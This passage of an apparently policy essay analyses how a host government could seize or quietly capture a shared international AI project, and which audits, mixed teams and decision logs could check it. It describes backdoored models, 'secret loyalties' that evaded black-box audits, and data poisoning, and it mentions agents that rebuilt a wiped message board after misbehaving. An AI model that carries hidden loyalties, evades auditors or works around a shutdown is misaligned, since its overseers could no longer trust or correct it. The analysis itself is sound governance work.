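If AI systems did most of the research on their successors, four months could be worth far more. At the pace of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, methods become about 1.4 times as efficient in four months. Forethought considers a scenario in which they become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. At a steady rate, that would make them about 46 times as efficient in four months.

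The lead in months need not grow in this scenario. If the rivals follow the same path four months later, they stay four months behind, but the system ahead of them is far more capable. The lead would lengthen if the host stopped publishing models and methods that rivals had been learning from, or if it used its AI to hinder them, for example by attacking their computers.

#### The computers

If the host seized machines, the other members would lose the use of them, which would not happen if it only copied the weights. If it could get past the permission checks, the host would gain up to half the project's capacity and could start training a successor at once. The machines would lose value as better chips came out, and the other members might be able to deny the host those chips.

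#### The staff

The host can't copy engineers. Foreign engineers can go home, and local ones can resign or work badly, though a government can make this difficult. The June order at first barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. A second letter, on 26 June, let them use Mythos 5, which was otherwise open only to approved organisations. The government may have realised that the company could not work properly without them, but this is only an inference.

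If the engineers leave, the host's copy of the model stays roughly as good as it was on the day of the seizure, and others catch up. How long the host stays ahead therefore depends more on the engineers than on the model file, until the model can do their work itself.

### Whether a takeover would pay

Let *p* be the chance that a takeover succeeds, *G* its value to the host if it does, and *L* what the host loses through retaliation whether or not it succeeds. The host can expect to gain from a takeover if *pG* is greater than *L*. If *p* is 60 per cent and *L* is 50 units, *G* must be more than about 83 units. The stop switch, the key and the foreign sites all lower *p*. The partners raise *L* by threatening to withhold chips, close markets or leave.

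Satellite navigation gives some idea of how large *L* can be. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone drove allies and rivals to spend tens of billions of dollars in total on their own systems, including Europe's Galileo. A host that seizes a shared AI project can expect its former partners to build their own as well.

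That loss comes slowly, and a government in a hurry may ignore it. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, but according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the key was satisfying the White House that the company could stop people from getting round the models' safeguards. Allied complaints seem to have mattered less.

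Deterrence may also weaken just when the others need it most. *G* grows as the model improves, and a government that expected the next version to decide the balance of world power might accept almost any sanction. Forethought expects American leaders to accept much larger losses if they believe this, and it proposes stop switches mainly for use after the project has created AGI. It also expects other governments to consider threats such as cyberattacks on data centres more seriously by then, because they would fear losing all their power. Both sides would have more to lose, and it is hard to say which would back down.

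### Capture that breaks no rule

A careful host might avoid a raid. It could gain much of the same control through the company that builds the model, the people who work there or the model itself, while the council continued to meet as usual.

#### The developer

Forethought's project would pay one or more companies to develop the AI. Its examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned.

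In 2026 the US government tried to impose its wishes on one of these companies, Anthropic, with mixed success. Anthropic had asked the Defense Department not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February the President told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. One court struck down the first label in August and another upheld the second in September, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The company could afford to refuse the department because its defence contract was worth up to $200 million, while its sales had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May.

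The June order was different because it was a legal command. Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but obeyed it the same day. A company developing a jointly owned model would probably obey a similar order, whatever its contract with the other members required. It might later win in court, as Anthropic partly did over the supply-chain labels, but the first ruling against those labels came more than two weeks after Anthropic sued.

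Governments can also get developers to comply without issuing an order. Ghaffary and Eastland report that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that a senior defence official promised to use export controls and other powers against companies that did not cooperate. A developer that expects such measures may change its plans before the government asks it to.

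The other owners might not know the rules their contractor was following. By mid-October 2026, the US government had not published its framework for reviewing advanced models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, a contractor might have to refuse to show a jointly owned model to some of its owners.

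#### The staff

A host has good reasons to tighten security around an AI project. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national responsibility and not leave it to the companies. The other members of a joint project would also want it protected from spies.

However, the host's security services might vet everyone who works on training and classify the training records. A German governor on the council might then lack clearance to read them, and an American engineer who described them to him might go to prison. The council could still vote on the budget, but it would depend on the host to learn what the money had paid for. The host would have an advantage like Comsat's over the early Intelsat committee, except that Comsat had to give members the information they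 needed.

#### The model

The host could also have the developer train the model to favour the host. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes several ways to do this. A *backdoor*, which is already feasible, makes a model misbehave when it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase. A model with a sophisticated *secret loyalty* would need no trigger. It would look for chances to advance one party's interests in many situations, while appearing to work normally.

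Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and initiative for this, but may acquire them soon. Researchers have already built test models with a limited form of secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents the first of these and reports that the loyalty evaded auditors who saw only the model's answers.

A model loyal to the host would give the host more complete control than a stolen one, because the other members would run it in their own ministries. Opening their encrypted copies after a raid would not help them, since every copy would have the same loyalty.

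The ban on such loyalties that Forethought wants in the AI's constitution is only as good as the members' ability to check it.

### Audits, mixed teams and records

#### Who does the audit

An audit by the host's own agency would not reassure the other members. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026), two former officials said that the White House had recently asked staff at the American government's small unit for testing AI models to report informally to a White House office. The unit had also stopped publishing its research. The unit's British counterpart has about eight times the budget, so at least one other likely founder could do serious audits of its own.

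The developer should not choose the auditor either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six signatories of an AI accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Those audits are useful for the companies' own boards, but a consortium would want auditors whom the non-host members appointed and paid, and who reported to all the members at once.

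Even good auditors may miss a hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Suppose the training data contain a billion documents and auditors read a million of them, chosen at random. The chance that their sample includes any of the 250 is about 22 per cent, and they would still have to recognise it. Automatic filters can scan everything, but the people who plant the documents may know what the filters detect.

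Auditors can learn more if they examine the weights and training logs as well as the model's answers, but this gives more people access to what everybody is trying to protect. The auditors could work on the project's own machines and take away only their reports, although a determined spy among them would still be a risk. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences underdeveloped, including data audits, model audits and monitoring of models in use.

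#### Engineers from several countries

Teams that mix staff from several members make secrecy harder. If every transfer of the weights needed an engineer from the host and one from another member, the host would have to deceive, bribe or exclude the other engineer to take the weights. People who work on training every day would also notice odd requests that a visiting auditor would not hear about.

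The June order shows how quickly a host can remove foreign staff. It covered foreign employees of an American company inside the United States and took effect within hours. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned clients that letting foreign staff use a controlled model could itself count as an export. A joint project would need a treaty clause exempting its staff from such rules, much as EUMETSAT's protocol exempts its equipment.

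If the host broke that clause and removed the foreign engineers, their removal could at least alert the other members. The engineers at each site could send home a signed report every day, and the other members could withhold the next permission to run the machines if a report was missing. Unless the host could bypass the permission checks, it would have to leave the engineers in place or lose the use of the machines.

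#### Approvals on record

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies write down each important decision before acting on it. The record would identify who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary naming the person responsible. If the content were secret, the company would still have to disclose that the record existed.

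That last rule would suit a consortium well. If the host classified a training decision, the other members would not see it, but they would know that it existed, who had made it and when. Each log entry should go to several countries as staff write it, so that nobody can alter it later.

A secret training run would not appear in the log. The other members could look for gaps by comparing the log with electricity use and the hours the chips were busy. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that a record makes people explain a decision but holds them to account only if it has consequences. The treaty could suspend the host's permission to train new models when a gap is unexplained, until inspectors have looked into it.

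### When a veto gets in the way of an emergency

All these checks slow the project down, and some emergencies require quick decisions. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project. It warns that the project could fall behind competitors, or that incompetence could let an AI system take control.

Suppose a hostile government is using AI to attack hospitals and power stations, and the project has an unreleased model that could find and repair the weaknesses. Six of the nine founders must agree to release it. If each founder's leader has a 70 per cent chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others, and everyone who answers agrees, the project has a 73 per cent chance of getting six approvals within the hour and a 99.6 per cent chance of getting three. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic because some leaders would want to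 take advice first.

The stop switch, which needs only three founders, is fast enough for most accidents, although a shutdown may have to be repeated. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when OpenAI wiped a message board its misbehaving agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

For emergencies that call for action, the founders could approve certain measures in advance. A duty officer might be allowed to use an unreleased model to repair software for 72 hours, on a fixed list of public services, with a full log. Stock exchanges similarly set in advance the level at which they halt trading, so that nobody has to invent a rule in a panic. The approved measures will never cover every emergency, and for the rest the project would still need approval from six founders.

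A host could also use an emergency as an excuse. The US government gave security reasons for its June order, and Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the concern. Under a joint treaty that let any founder order a two-day pause, the United States could have stopped Fable 5 at once. To extend the pause, it would have had to persuade two other founders, and probably to show them its evidence. In fact the model stayed off for almost three weeks, until 1 July. But if the danger had been real and the evidence too secret to share, the need for two partners' agreement could have put the model back into use while it was still dangerous.

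The founders could accept that risk and still withhold the emergency powers a host would most want. No emergency should allow one government to move the weights, send foreign staff home or change the key. A military attack on the site might be an exception. The founders could prepare for one by choosing a foreign site that already holds an encrypted copy of the weights, so that staff could wipe the threatened machines without moving anything.
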